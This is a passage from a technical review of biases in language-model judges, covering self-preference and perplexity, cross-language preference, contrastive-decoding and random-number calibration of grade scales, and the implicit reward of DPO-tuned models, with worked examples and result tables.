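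The researchers left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available. The open model oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, yet it tended to underrate its own responses. If those responses had lower perplexity for it than other models' text did, as the researchers find is usual, the perplexity explanation implies that it should have overrated them.

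The researchers didn't change any response's perplexity, so they can show that perplexity correlates with a judge's preferences but not that it causes them. Low-perplexity responses may also differ in style or length. Comparison with human votes helps rule out differences in quality, but not every other property that judges and people might weigh differently.

### Perplexity or self-recognition?

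Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid human votes on two of their three tests by using criteria a program can check. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the judge decides whether code passes a given check, and running the code shows whether the judge is right. IFEval tests whether responses follow instructions such as "no commas". The third test, HealthBench, applies more subjective criteria to medical conversations and uses the majority vote of five judges as the reference.

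The self-preference ratio covers only criteria that an output fails. It is the rate at which a judge wrongly marks those criteria as met in its own outputs, divided by its average rate for outputs from unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1, even if its error rates are high.

Pombal and colleagues divided all the outputs into quarters by their perplexity to each of nine judges with public weights. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. The table shows the self-preference ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets.

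| Test | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own outputs recognised | Own outputs not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 among outputs with the same perplexity. On LiveCodeBench it remained well above 1 in the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. This is evidence against this explanation, but perplexity still varies within that quarter, and a judge's own code may still have been more predictable than the other code in it. In the same quarter, the ratio was barely above 1 on HealthBench, and there was no self-preference on IFEval. Few of the judges' own outputs fell into the higher quarters, so the ratios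 there are unreliable.

The LiveCodeBench results divide more clearly by self-recognition. Judges were lenient with code they recognised as their own and strict with their own code when they didn't recognise it. But recognition may not cause the leniency, because a judge may label code as its own because it looks correct, and then pass it for the same reason. Recognition may also depend partly on perplexity.

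GPT-5, the study's most extreme judge, is again missing from the perplexity analysis. On LiveCodeBench, it wrongly passed 38.0% of the checks that its own code failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for code by unrelated models. Some of this gap could arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. On checks that both its own code and GPT-oss-120B's failed, GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own 7.1 times as often, though it may also favour GPT-oss-120B, which comes from the same developer. The ratio was 5.5 on failures shared with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

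### Holding the wording constant

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of wording more directly by removing differences in it. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeating the task 30 times. The same models then graded the selections. No model wrote any of the text, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

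Seven of the ten judges gave higher average grades to their own selections than to other models' selections. The difference was 0.003 on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same grades.

In a second experiment, the judges graded selections labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They gave grades about 0.43 points higher under the first label, regardless of who had made the selection. The selections had the same wording under both labels, so their likelihood cannot explain this effect.

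Chae and colleagues also treat the first experiment as evidence against the familiarity account, arguing that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure perplexity, and choosing sentences is different from writing them. If self-preference comes from the probability of a model's own phrasing, it should disappear when every model has to use the same sentences, as it did in that experiment. The label experiment shows that believed authorship can affect grades, but most judges in practice receive no such label.

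### When the answers are in different languages

Translation changes how probable an answer is while largely preserving its meaning. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used professional translations of MMLU questions into 14 languages. They showed each judge a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. They then swapped the languages to compare how often the judge picked the right answer when it was in English and when it wasn't. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, although the prompt told them to ignore language.

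Perplexity was difficult to measure fairly, because a bare answer can have high perplexity under a model that would normally phrase it differently. The researchers collected each judge's usual response to a question and had GPT-4.1 adapt both answers to that style. They then measured perplexity over only the words that differed between the two.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for many languages, they report correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. They then compared two regressions:

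preference = α₀ + α₁ × perplexity difference

preference = β₀ + β₁ × perplexity difference + a separate term for each pair of languages

Here the preference is the difference between the log-probabilities of choosing each answer, and the perplexity difference is also on a log scale. If perplexity explained all the language bias, the extra terms in the second regression would not improve the fit. They improved it substantially for Yoruba and other languages with little training data, but only slightly for Chinese.

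This design gives good evidence that language affects preferences, because the researchers controlled which answer appeared in which language. It gives weaker evidence that something other than perplexity causes the effect. If the perplexity measurements are noisy, the first regression will underestimate the effect of perplexity, and the language terms can absorb some of it because languages differ in their average perplexity. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Tokenisers may add to it by splitting some languages into many more pieces than English, which makes per-token measures hard to compare across languages. Part of the remaining bias could also reflect poor comprehension, since two of the judges performed near chance on Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language.

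### Subtracting the gold judges' verdict

A judge that prefers its own response may simply have written the better one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, try to remove this confound with the DBG score, which is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own response minus the percentage in which gold judges prefer it. The gold judges are other models that serve as the standard of quality. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own responses to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, and the gold judges preferred them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen with Llama instead might have suggested that Qwen was biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's responses only 50.0% of the time.

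The derivation treats a judge's score for a response as the response's quality plus a bias. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's own response and the other one, and let b be the judge's bias toward its own. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns these quantities into a probability of choosing the judge's own response. With unbiased gold judges,

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

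If b is zero, the difference is zero no matter how good the judge's own responses are. In practice, the gold verdict is a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the derivation assumes that their biases are small or cancel out.

They won't cancel out if all three judges are biased in the same direction. Suppose the gold judges have a bias s toward the evaluated model's response, perhaps because its wording is probable to most language models. The evaluated judge shares this bias and has an additional bias u toward its own text. The score becomes

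DBG = average of [σ(δ + s + u) − σ(δ + s)]

When u is zero, the DBG score is zero, however large s is. For example, if two responses are equally good (δ = 0), with s = 0.8 and u = 0.2, the judge chooses its own response 73.1% of the time and the gold judges choose it 69.0% of the time, so the DBG score is 4.1 points. An unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time, so the bias that the score is meant to measure is 23.1 points, and subtracting the gold judges' rate removes 19.0 of them.

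This matters for the dispute over perplexity because models trained on similar text are likely to assign high probability to many of the same phrases. If self-preference comes from likelihood, the gold judges will probably share some of it. Subtracting their scores as a baseline would then remove part of the bias that the DBG score is meant to measure.

Pombal and colleagues found errors of this kind in judges from five model families. On checks that every tested model's output had failed, the judges tended to wrongly give a verdict of "met" on the same items. On HealthBench, GPT-oss-120B's self-preference ratio was 1.00 when it was one of the five judges used to set the reference, and 1.26 when the researchers excluded its model family from the reference.

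Chen and colleagues chose gold judges from different families than the models they tested, which avoids that problem. This may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. In medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with the ranking given by a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, and judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. This comparison would also miss any bias shared by the whole panel.

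To check the gold verdicts, Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of responses from two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's response in 63% of pairs, and the gold judges did so in 66%. People and judges agreed on 74 pairs, compared with about 54 expected by chance at those rates. The similar totals are reassuring, but they don't show whether the gold judges' errors favour probable text. Applying Ohi and colleagues' bias score to the gold judges could test this.

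The DBG score can also be high when a judge guesses. A judge that guesses at random chooses its own response half the time. If the gold judges choose that response only 5% of the time, the DBG score is 45 points without any self-preference. This may explain much of the 41.7 points that Chen and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model paired with a much stronger one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a baseline for guessing. They take questions on which the judge's own response lost according to the reference, and replace that response with another model's losing response. They define self-preference as the extra probability the judge gives its own losing response over the other model's. On the general chatbot questions that Chen and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave its own losing responses an average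 probability of 49.8%, and other models' losing responses almost exactly the same. Across reruns of four earlier studies, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

Some of the bias remained, and Gemma-2-9B still gave its own losing responses 22.9 points more than the substitutes. Perplexity could explain this, because the judge may assign a higher probability to its own response than to the substitute. For open-ended questions, Roytburg and colleagues also use models to decide which responses lost, and warn that these labels may contain other biases.

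Chen and colleagues did change the wording, by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style. They removed that model from the gold judges for this test. With an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that style causes part of the bias, but rewriting makes a response both less familiar to the judge and harder for it to recognise as its own. Measuring perplexity and self-recognition before and after the rewriting would help separate these two effects.

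### Likelihood against a prompted judge

Whether a preference for probable text is a fault depends on how often the probable text is right. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, report a case where likelihood did better than a prompted judge. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, they took a summary of earlier research, the paper's research question and 16 possible hypotheses, of which one was the paper's own and 15 were incorrect.

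Seven open-weight models scored each hypothesis by its average log-probability per token, given the background and question. A second score used the raw output value for each token, before conversion to a probability. The researchers compared both scores with the choices of GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since superseded. They gave it all 16 hypotheses and asked it to list the top five.

| Method | Correct hypothesis ranked first (%) | Correct hypothesis in top five (%) |
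|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| Average log-probability, seven models | 33.1 | 62.1 |
| Average raw value, seven models | 32.8 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6 | 41.7 |

The best single result was 53.1%, from Llama 3.2 1B with raw values, but the researchers picked it out of 14 combinations after seeing the results. They tested only one prompted model with one prompt, so a better prompt or a newer judge might close the gap.

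The likelihood result may have little to do with scientific judgement. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that experts wrote the correct hypotheses, which may be more fluent than the alternatives. The results by model size give this explanation some support. Selecting by average log-probability was correct 32.2% of the time with a model of one billion parameters and 27.8% with one of 20 billion. If the selection depended on understanding the science, the larger model should have done better, although the two also differed in their training.

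A baseline without the background or research question would show how much they contribute to the result. The program would score the same 16 hypotheses after only the word "Hypothesis:". If the correct one still ranked first about a third of the time, the models would be picking it out from its text alone. If it ranked first only about 6% of the time, the rate expected by chance, the background and question would account for nearly all of the result.

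Subtracting this baseline, as PMI does, would favour the hypothesis whose likelihood rose most when the background and question were added. If the paper's hypothesis had scored highest only because of its polished writing, it could lose its lead. But the subtraction would also remove from the score what the model has learned about the subject, as it may have done on ARC-Easy.

A hypothesis that repeats words from the background becomes more probable whether or not it is right, so the gain isn't a pure measure of scientific fit either. Scoring each hypothesis after the background and question from a different paper in the same field would show how much of the gain comes from the general topic. To test the effect of polish, the researchers could have one model rewrite all 16 hypotheses in the same style and then score them again.

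## Can a weaker model serve as the baseline for a judge?

A placeholder such as "N/A" reveals a judge's preference for certain grades only if the preference is the same when the judge reads a real text. A smaller model can provide a baseline for the real text. It receives the same prompt as the judge, and the program subtracts its log-probabilities from the judge's. The subtraction should cancel the errors that both models make and keep what only the larger one has learned, but it also penalises what the smaller model gets right.

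### Contrastive decoding in text generation

The method comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, who wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. Text made of the most probable next words tends to be repetitive, and small models have this fault more than large ones. The researchers therefore scored each possible next token by

log P_large(token | text so far) − log P_small(token | text so far)

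In one example, the large model gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, lower than that of repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu". Subtracting the small model's log-probabilities puts "1961" first. PMI is a special case of this subtraction that uses the large model without the prompt in place of the small model.

The plain difference can score implausible tokens too high and obvious ones too low. In the same example, the nonsense token "NetMessage" has a probability of about 3 in a billion under the large model, but its probability under the small model is so much lower that it gets the highest score of all. The second half of "unicorn" scores close to zero because it is nearly certain under both models. To prevent such errors, Li, Holtzman and colleagues consider only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's first choice. Without this rule, a measure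 of how closely the output resembles human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The rule doesn't fully protect answers that are likely under both models. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities* (Chang, Peng et al., 2024) calls this problem "obvious blindness". In its example, both models give "bees" a high probability, but "invertebrates" is plausible only under the large one. The subtraction then ranks "invertebrates" first, although "bees" is the better answer.

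In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) gave the small model a reduced weight and tried several baselines for LLaMA-65B. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems it solved with each.

| Baseline | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the way through training | 57.0 |
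| 7 billion parameters, fully trained | 49.9 |

The last two baselines are the same size, so the harm came from how much training the fully trained one had. A baseline can also be too weak. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues used a model that predicts each word from the previous two as the baseline, the generated text was poor because that model's mistakes differed from the large model's.

O'Brien and Lewis also used the weighted difference to rank multiple-choice answers. At the higher of two weights, it raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 84.2% to 88.0% on HellaSwag, where PMI had lowered GPT-3's accuracy. Both LLaMA models were given the passage, which PMI's baseline leaves out. On ARC-Easy, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, perhaps because the small model had learned many of the same stock answers.

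### One scale with four sets of labels

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the subtraction to the grades a judge gives. The judges rated summaries from SummEval, a set of 1,600 human-graded summaries of 100 news articles, on a five-point scale labelled 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Relabelling the scale only adds a constant to every grade, so a consistent judge would have the same rank correlation with the human grades each time. But Llama 3.1 8B's correlation for coherence ranged from 0.257 to 0.426. Fujinuma calls this sensitivity "score range bias".

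Larger judges are sensitive to the scale too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Each judge's rescaled grades agreed well across scales on sentence similarity, but much less on SummEval. These scales differ in width as well as labels, so the result is broader than Fujinuma's.

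The judges overused particular grades. On the 2–6 scale, the 3B and 8B Llama models mostly gave a 4, and Qwen 2.5 7B favoured 2. Qwen 2.5 3B's apparent preference for 2 is partly an artefact, because about 98% of its outputs contained no usable grade and Fujinuma's program recorded these as 2, the lowest grade on the scale. The scores the models gave each digit before writing anything are better evidence. On the 0–4 scale, 2 had the highest score in both the 3B and 7B models, and its lead shrank as the models got larger.

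The corrected score for each grade is

log P_judge(grade | prompt) − λ log P_small(grade | prompt)

The weight λ controls how much of the baseline to subtract. Suppose a good summary and an average one get these invented probabilities on the 2–6 scale, and the small model gives both the same probabilities.

| Grade | Judge, good summary | Judge, average summary | Small model, either summary |
|---|---|---|---|
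| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without a correction, both summaries get a 4. With λ = 0.1, the good summary moves up to 5, because its 4 was only slightly more likely than its 5, and the average one stays at 4. With λ = 1, both get a 5, so the scores again don't distinguish them.

Fujinuma used ten held-out articles to choose λ from 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 separately for each scale and pair of models. The search also set a temperature, which divides the small model's raw token scores and so weakens or strengthens the subtraction. For the two most successful pairs, Llama 8B with a 1B baseline and Qwen 14B with a 3B baseline, λ was always 0.01 or 0.1.

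### Gains on some scales and losses on others

The table gives the Spearman (rank) correlation with human coherence grades.

| Scale | Llama 8B alone | Llama 8B, 1B baseline | Qwen 14B alone | Qwen 14B, 3B baseline | Qwen 14B, 7B baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.444 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.282 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.412 |
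| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.402 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.385 |

The smaller baselines raised the average for both judges and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst scales. Most of the gain came from scales on which the judge had done badly. Llama did slightly worse on its two best scales, 0–4 and 3–7, but within the margins of error. Qwen 14B hardly changed on 1–5 because the search had selected λ = 0.01 and a temperature of 4, which almost eliminates the correction.

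Contrastive decoding raised Qwen's agreement with people to 0.426 on the 2–6 scale, and imitation of a larger model is unlikely to explain the gain. Chang and colleagues prove that contrastive decoding imitates a larger model if a token's raw score changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. With the settings used here (λ = 0.1, temperature 1), their formula gives a model of about 17 billion parameters. That is only slightly larger than Qwen 14B, which agreed with people less on this scale than Qwen 7B did (0.313 against 0.355).

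The correction helped less on other tasks and criteria. On BigGen-Bench, a broader test of generated text, the average correlation rose from 0.349 to 0.352 for Llama 8B and from 0.500 to 0.517 for Qwen 14B. When Qwen 7B graded summaries for relevance with a 3B baseline, its average correlation fell from 0.371 to 0.299. Most of the drop came from the 2–6 scale, where the correlation fell from 0.398 to 0.134. The search had chosen λ = 1 for that scale because it performed best on ten articles, but it performed very badly on the other ninety.

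### When the baseline is a good judge

Replacing the 3B baseline with the 7B model cut Qwen 14B's correlation with human grades on the 1–5 scale from 0.470 to 0.282. Fujinuma attributes this to the larger baseline penalising correct grades. The 7B model shares more of the judge's valid signal as well as its bias, and the subtraction removes both. On its own, the 7B model had a correlation of 0.370 with the human grades on this scale.

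The other scales fit this explanation reasonably well. On 0–4, the 7B model was a poorer judge, with a correlation of 0.245, and subtracting it did little harm. On 2–6 and 3–7, the 7B model was nearly as good as on 1–5, but Qwen 14B had a large bias to remove, so the subtraction helped more than it hurt. On 1–5, Qwen 14B was already at its best and had little to gain.

Shared signal is probably not the whole explanation, because the weight also matters. If the baseline were identical to the judge, subtracting it with any weight below 1 would shrink all the log-probabilities by the same factor and leave the top grade unchanged. The baseline can reverse a correct grade only if it is more confident in that grade than the judge is, or if its weight is too large. The smallest weight in Fujinuma's search would have left Qwen 14B close to its uncorrected 0.468. Fujinuma's lists of tuned weights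 omit the 7B baseline, so a poor choice of weight may have caused part of the loss.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods*, found a similar pattern when they scored whole conversations by the difference between two models. With an 11-billion-parameter T5 as the larger model, the correlation with human coherence ratings fell from 0.59 to 0.52 when the baseline changed from the smallest T5 to the next size up. When the larger model was itself weaker, the same change of baseline lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.39. They also trained a small classifier to combine the differences across tokens, so these figures don't come from subtraction alone.

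Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, rated the SummEval summaries by the probability of their text, without asking for a grade. The plain log ratio of Llama 8B to Llama 3B had an average correlation of 0.429 with human ratings, below the 0.457 of the 8B model alone. They point out that a ratio cannot distinguish a token to which both models give 0.9 from one to which both give 0.1. Their alternative scores each token by

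log |P_large − 0.1 × P_small|

This raised the correlation to 0.498. It also lowered Ohi and colleagues' measure of likelihood bias from 0.381 to 0.240, and the correlation between score and summary length from 0.344 to 0.201.

The formula takes an absolute value, so it can raise a word's score instead of lowering it. In one translation example, the large model gives the word "logo" a probability of 0.0005 and the small model gives it 0.066. Subtracting a tenth of 0.066 from 0.0005 gives about -0.006, so the word scores 0.006, over ten times its original probability. This change moved the translation to first place, where people had also ranked it. But the score rose because the small model gave the word a much higher probability than the large one did, so some of the method's success may come from combining the two models' probabilities rather than from cancelling shared errors.

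### Random numbers as the baseline

Asato and colleagues avoid the problem of shared signal by turning their random-number test into a baseline, which never sees the text. They average the digit probabilities over ten wordings of the request. For a scale with n grades, the correction for grade y is

B(y) = log(1/n) − log P_random(y)

The program adds λB(y) to the judge's raw score for each grade y. Since log(1/n) is the same for every grade, this amounts to subtracting λ log P_random(y), as in contrastive decoding. The final grade is the average of the possible grades, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

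This baseline is the same for every text, so it contains no information about which texts are good, but it also can't correct a preference that appears only with certain texts. The same is true of an empty input, but requesting a random number directly avoids the need for a placeholder that might itself deserve a low grade. In a second version, the researchers put the grading instructions before this request, which often changed the preferred digits considerably.

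They tested five judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Random number | Random number with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
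| Helpfulness of responses | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |

The version with instructions did best on two tasks, and contextual calibration did best on the other two. About four fifths of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 8B, which rose from 7.5 to 47.0. Qwen 14B and Mistral 7B were already near 80 and gained half a point or less.

The helpfulness results show that the random number a judge produces most often can differ from the grade it gives most often. People gave most of these responses high grades, most commonly 4, but every judge except Prometheus gave mainly 3s. When prompted for random numbers, the judges seldom produced 3, so the correction made a grade of 3 even more likely.

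These summary results don't show whether random numbers or a weaker model is the better baseline. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B to grade the coherence of SummEval summaries from 1 to 5, but they used different prompts and calculated the grade differently. The model's uncorrected correlation was 0.309 in Fujinuma's study and 0.136 in the other, a gap larger than the gain from either correction.

The weight is also hard to set for random numbers. When Asato and colleagues searched weights up to 10 instead of 1, the average on summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4, below the uncorrected score. The larger weights had scored better on the 320 summaries used for tuning.

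An evaluator with human grades for tuning could use them to choose the scale instead. In Fujinuma's results, uncorrected Llama 8B scored higher on the 3–7 scale (0.426) than the corrected version did on any scale, and uncorrected Qwen 14B on 1–5 (0.468) almost matched its best corrected result. Choosing the best scale after seeing the results somewhat inflates these scores. But Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that changing the score range reduced the overuse of certain grades more than sampling at a different temperature or recalibrating the grade probabilities did.

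Sato and colleagues compared four models before and after training to follow instructions and human preferences. On a scale of 0–9, the trained versions gave mostly 8s, while the untrained versions' grades were more spread out. An untrained model may therefore be a poor baseline for a trained judge, because it lacks the tendency to give 8s that the subtraction is supposed to cancel. The spread could also come from untrained models grading almost at random, in which case subtracting their grades would mainly add noise.

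## Is the log ratio of a preference-tuned model a reliable judge?

A smaller model can be a poor baseline because it shares too much of the judge's skill or too little of its bias. The model that preference training started from is a closer match, since the tuned model began as a copy of it. An evaluator can score any response by how much the training changed its probability, without writing a judging prompt. In theory, this score ranks two responses to the same prompt exactly as the people who supplied the preferences would. In recent tests on chat responses, it has usually been less accurate than an explicit reward model, and researchers disagree about why.

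### Deriving the implicit reward

Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually start from a model that already follows instructions, the reference model. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers assume that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

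P(y₁ preferred) = σ[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the DBG score. The older procedure fits an explicit reward model to these comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's reward. A chatbot trained only for reward could drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers add a penalty for leaving the reference model. Training then looks for the response probabilities P that maximise

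average over responses from P of: r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

average of log [P(y | x) / (P_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator does not add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives a proper set of probabilities:

P\*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

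The quantity to minimise is now the average of log [P(y | x) / P\*(y | x)], minus log Z(x). The average is never negative and equals zero only when P and P\* are identical, while log Z(x) doesn't depend on P at all. The best chatbot is therefore P\*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [P\*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second takes a lot of computation even to estimate, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid computing it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, and Z(x) is the same for two responses to one prompt, so the second term cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts the two implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot to make people's choices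 as probable as possible. DPO needs no explicit reward model. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly.

### Comparisons across prompts

The cancellation fails when the responses belong to different prompts. In this invented example, β is 1 and the reference model gives each of two possible responses a probability of 0.5.

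| Prompt and response | True reward | Tuned probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better response | 5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Prompt A, worse response | 4 | 0.27 | −0.62 |
| Prompt B, better response | 1 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Prompt B, worse response | −2 | 0.05 | −2.36 |

The implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by exactly as much as their true rewards, but the order can reverse when the responses are to different prompts. The better response to prompt B has the highest implicit reward of the four, although both responses to prompt A have higher true rewards. Prompt A's alternatives were all good, so there was less reason to move probability from one to the other during training.

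An explicit reward model trained on comparisons within a prompt has a similar problem. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because such functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best chatbot. Preference data therefore cannot determine that amount. DPO sets it by convention so that the average of e^(implicit reward/β) over the reference model's own responses is one for every prompt. The implicit reward thus measures how a response compares with what the reference model would have written for that prompt.

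An evaluator can still compare two chatbots by their average implicit reward on the same list of prompts, since the Z(x) terms cancel. But a fixed score cutoff, which a developer might use to filter training data, would favour some prompts over others simply because Z(x) varies between prompts.

### What the reference model removes

The formula for P\* also gives the log-likelihood of a response under the tuned model:

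log P\*(y | x) = log P_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The tuned model's raw log-likelihood still reflects whatever made the response probable or improbable before preference training, such as its length and choice of words. Suppose β is 0.1, a short reply has a reward of 1 and a reference log-likelihood of −20, and a longer, better reply has a reward of 3 and a reference log-likelihood of −60. Leaving out log Z(x), which is the same for both, the tuned model's log-likelihoods are −10 and −30, so the short reply scores higher. Subtracting the reference log-likelihoods leaves 10 and 30, and multiplying by β recovers the rewards.

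This ratio has the same form as PMI, but in theory subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the signal that the two models share. Tuning adds the whole reward to the reference log-likelihood, so subtracting that log-likelihood leaves the reward intact, even if the reference model was already a good judge.

That holds only if training reaches P\*. Real training uses a limited set of comparisons, and on other responses the log ratio measures whatever the training happened to change. Suppose the reference model already gave the better of two responses a higher probability, and training changed neither probability. Both log ratios are then zero, so the two responses tie and the reference model's correct ranking is lost.

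The log ratio can also vary with length, because it is a sum over tokens. Dividing by the reference model's probability cancels the drop in probability that both models assign to each extra token, but not a small change that training made to most tokens. Suppose training raised the log-probability of typical chatbot prose by 0.01 per token, and a correct answer adds another 3. A correct response of 100 tokens then scores 1 + 3 = 4, while a wrong one of 500 tokens scores 5. If training had lowered the log-probability of typical tokens instead, the error would favour short responses.

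The formula doesn't make such a bias inevitable, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a log ratio can represent any reward function up to the part that depends only on the prompt, including one that ignores length. But actual models show biases in both directions. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each in a short version, a long one, and a long one with formatting. Tulu-2-DPO-13B, a preference-tuned model, ranked the correct response higher 86.9% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, but only 37.7% of the time when the incorrect one did. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also trained with DPO, showed the opposite pattern, with 57.5% and 69.4% respectively. Explicit reward models have length biases too, so a length bias doesn't distinguish the two types, but it is a reason to check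 each model.

### Scoring with no reference, or the wrong one

Some developers release a preference-tuned model without saying which reference model they used. An evaluator then has to guess the reference or leave it out. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, tested both options on RewardBench, their collection of prompts with one better and one worse response. They scored 14 DPO models with and without the reference. Average accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.9% without it, where guessing would get 50%. The losses were very uneven:

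| Section of RewardBench | Average change without the reference (points) |
|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and subtle differences) | −20.8 |
| Safety | −28.3 |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | +3.2 |

Length is unlikely to explain the large losses. Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the better response was about as long as the worse one or shorter, so length alone should have made the reference-free score look good. The reference probably removed differences in how common the responses' wording and content were.

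In the reasoning section, most pairs consist of a correct piece of code and a faulty one, often only a token or two apart, so the reference model has little difference in length or wording to correct for. The reference model may also already give the faulty code a lower probability. Subtracting its log probability would then remove useful evidence, as PMI seems to do on ARC-Easy.

In the chat section, removing the reference raised the scores of three Qwen models by 25 to 36 points and lowered those of the other 11 models by an average of 8.8, so the overall average changed little. Qwen's developers hadn't documented their reference model, so the benchmark may have subtracted the wrong one. That can't fully explain the gains, because the same three models lost about 30 points each on Chat Hard when the reference was removed.

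Lambert and colleagues also deliberately used a wrong reference, a similar model from which training had not started. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, which is worse than using no reference. The formula suggests why. With a wrong reference, the score becomes

r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) + [log P_ref(y | x) − log P_wrong(y | x)]

The bracketed term compares two models that played no part in the preference training, and it sums over every token. Suppose their log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.05 per token on one 300-token response and agree on the other. This creates a gap of 15 between the two scores, whereas a real reward difference of 1 contributes only 10 when β is 0.1. A mismatched baseline can therefore add more error than it removes, even when the two reference models look interchangeable.

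### Comparisons with explicit reward models

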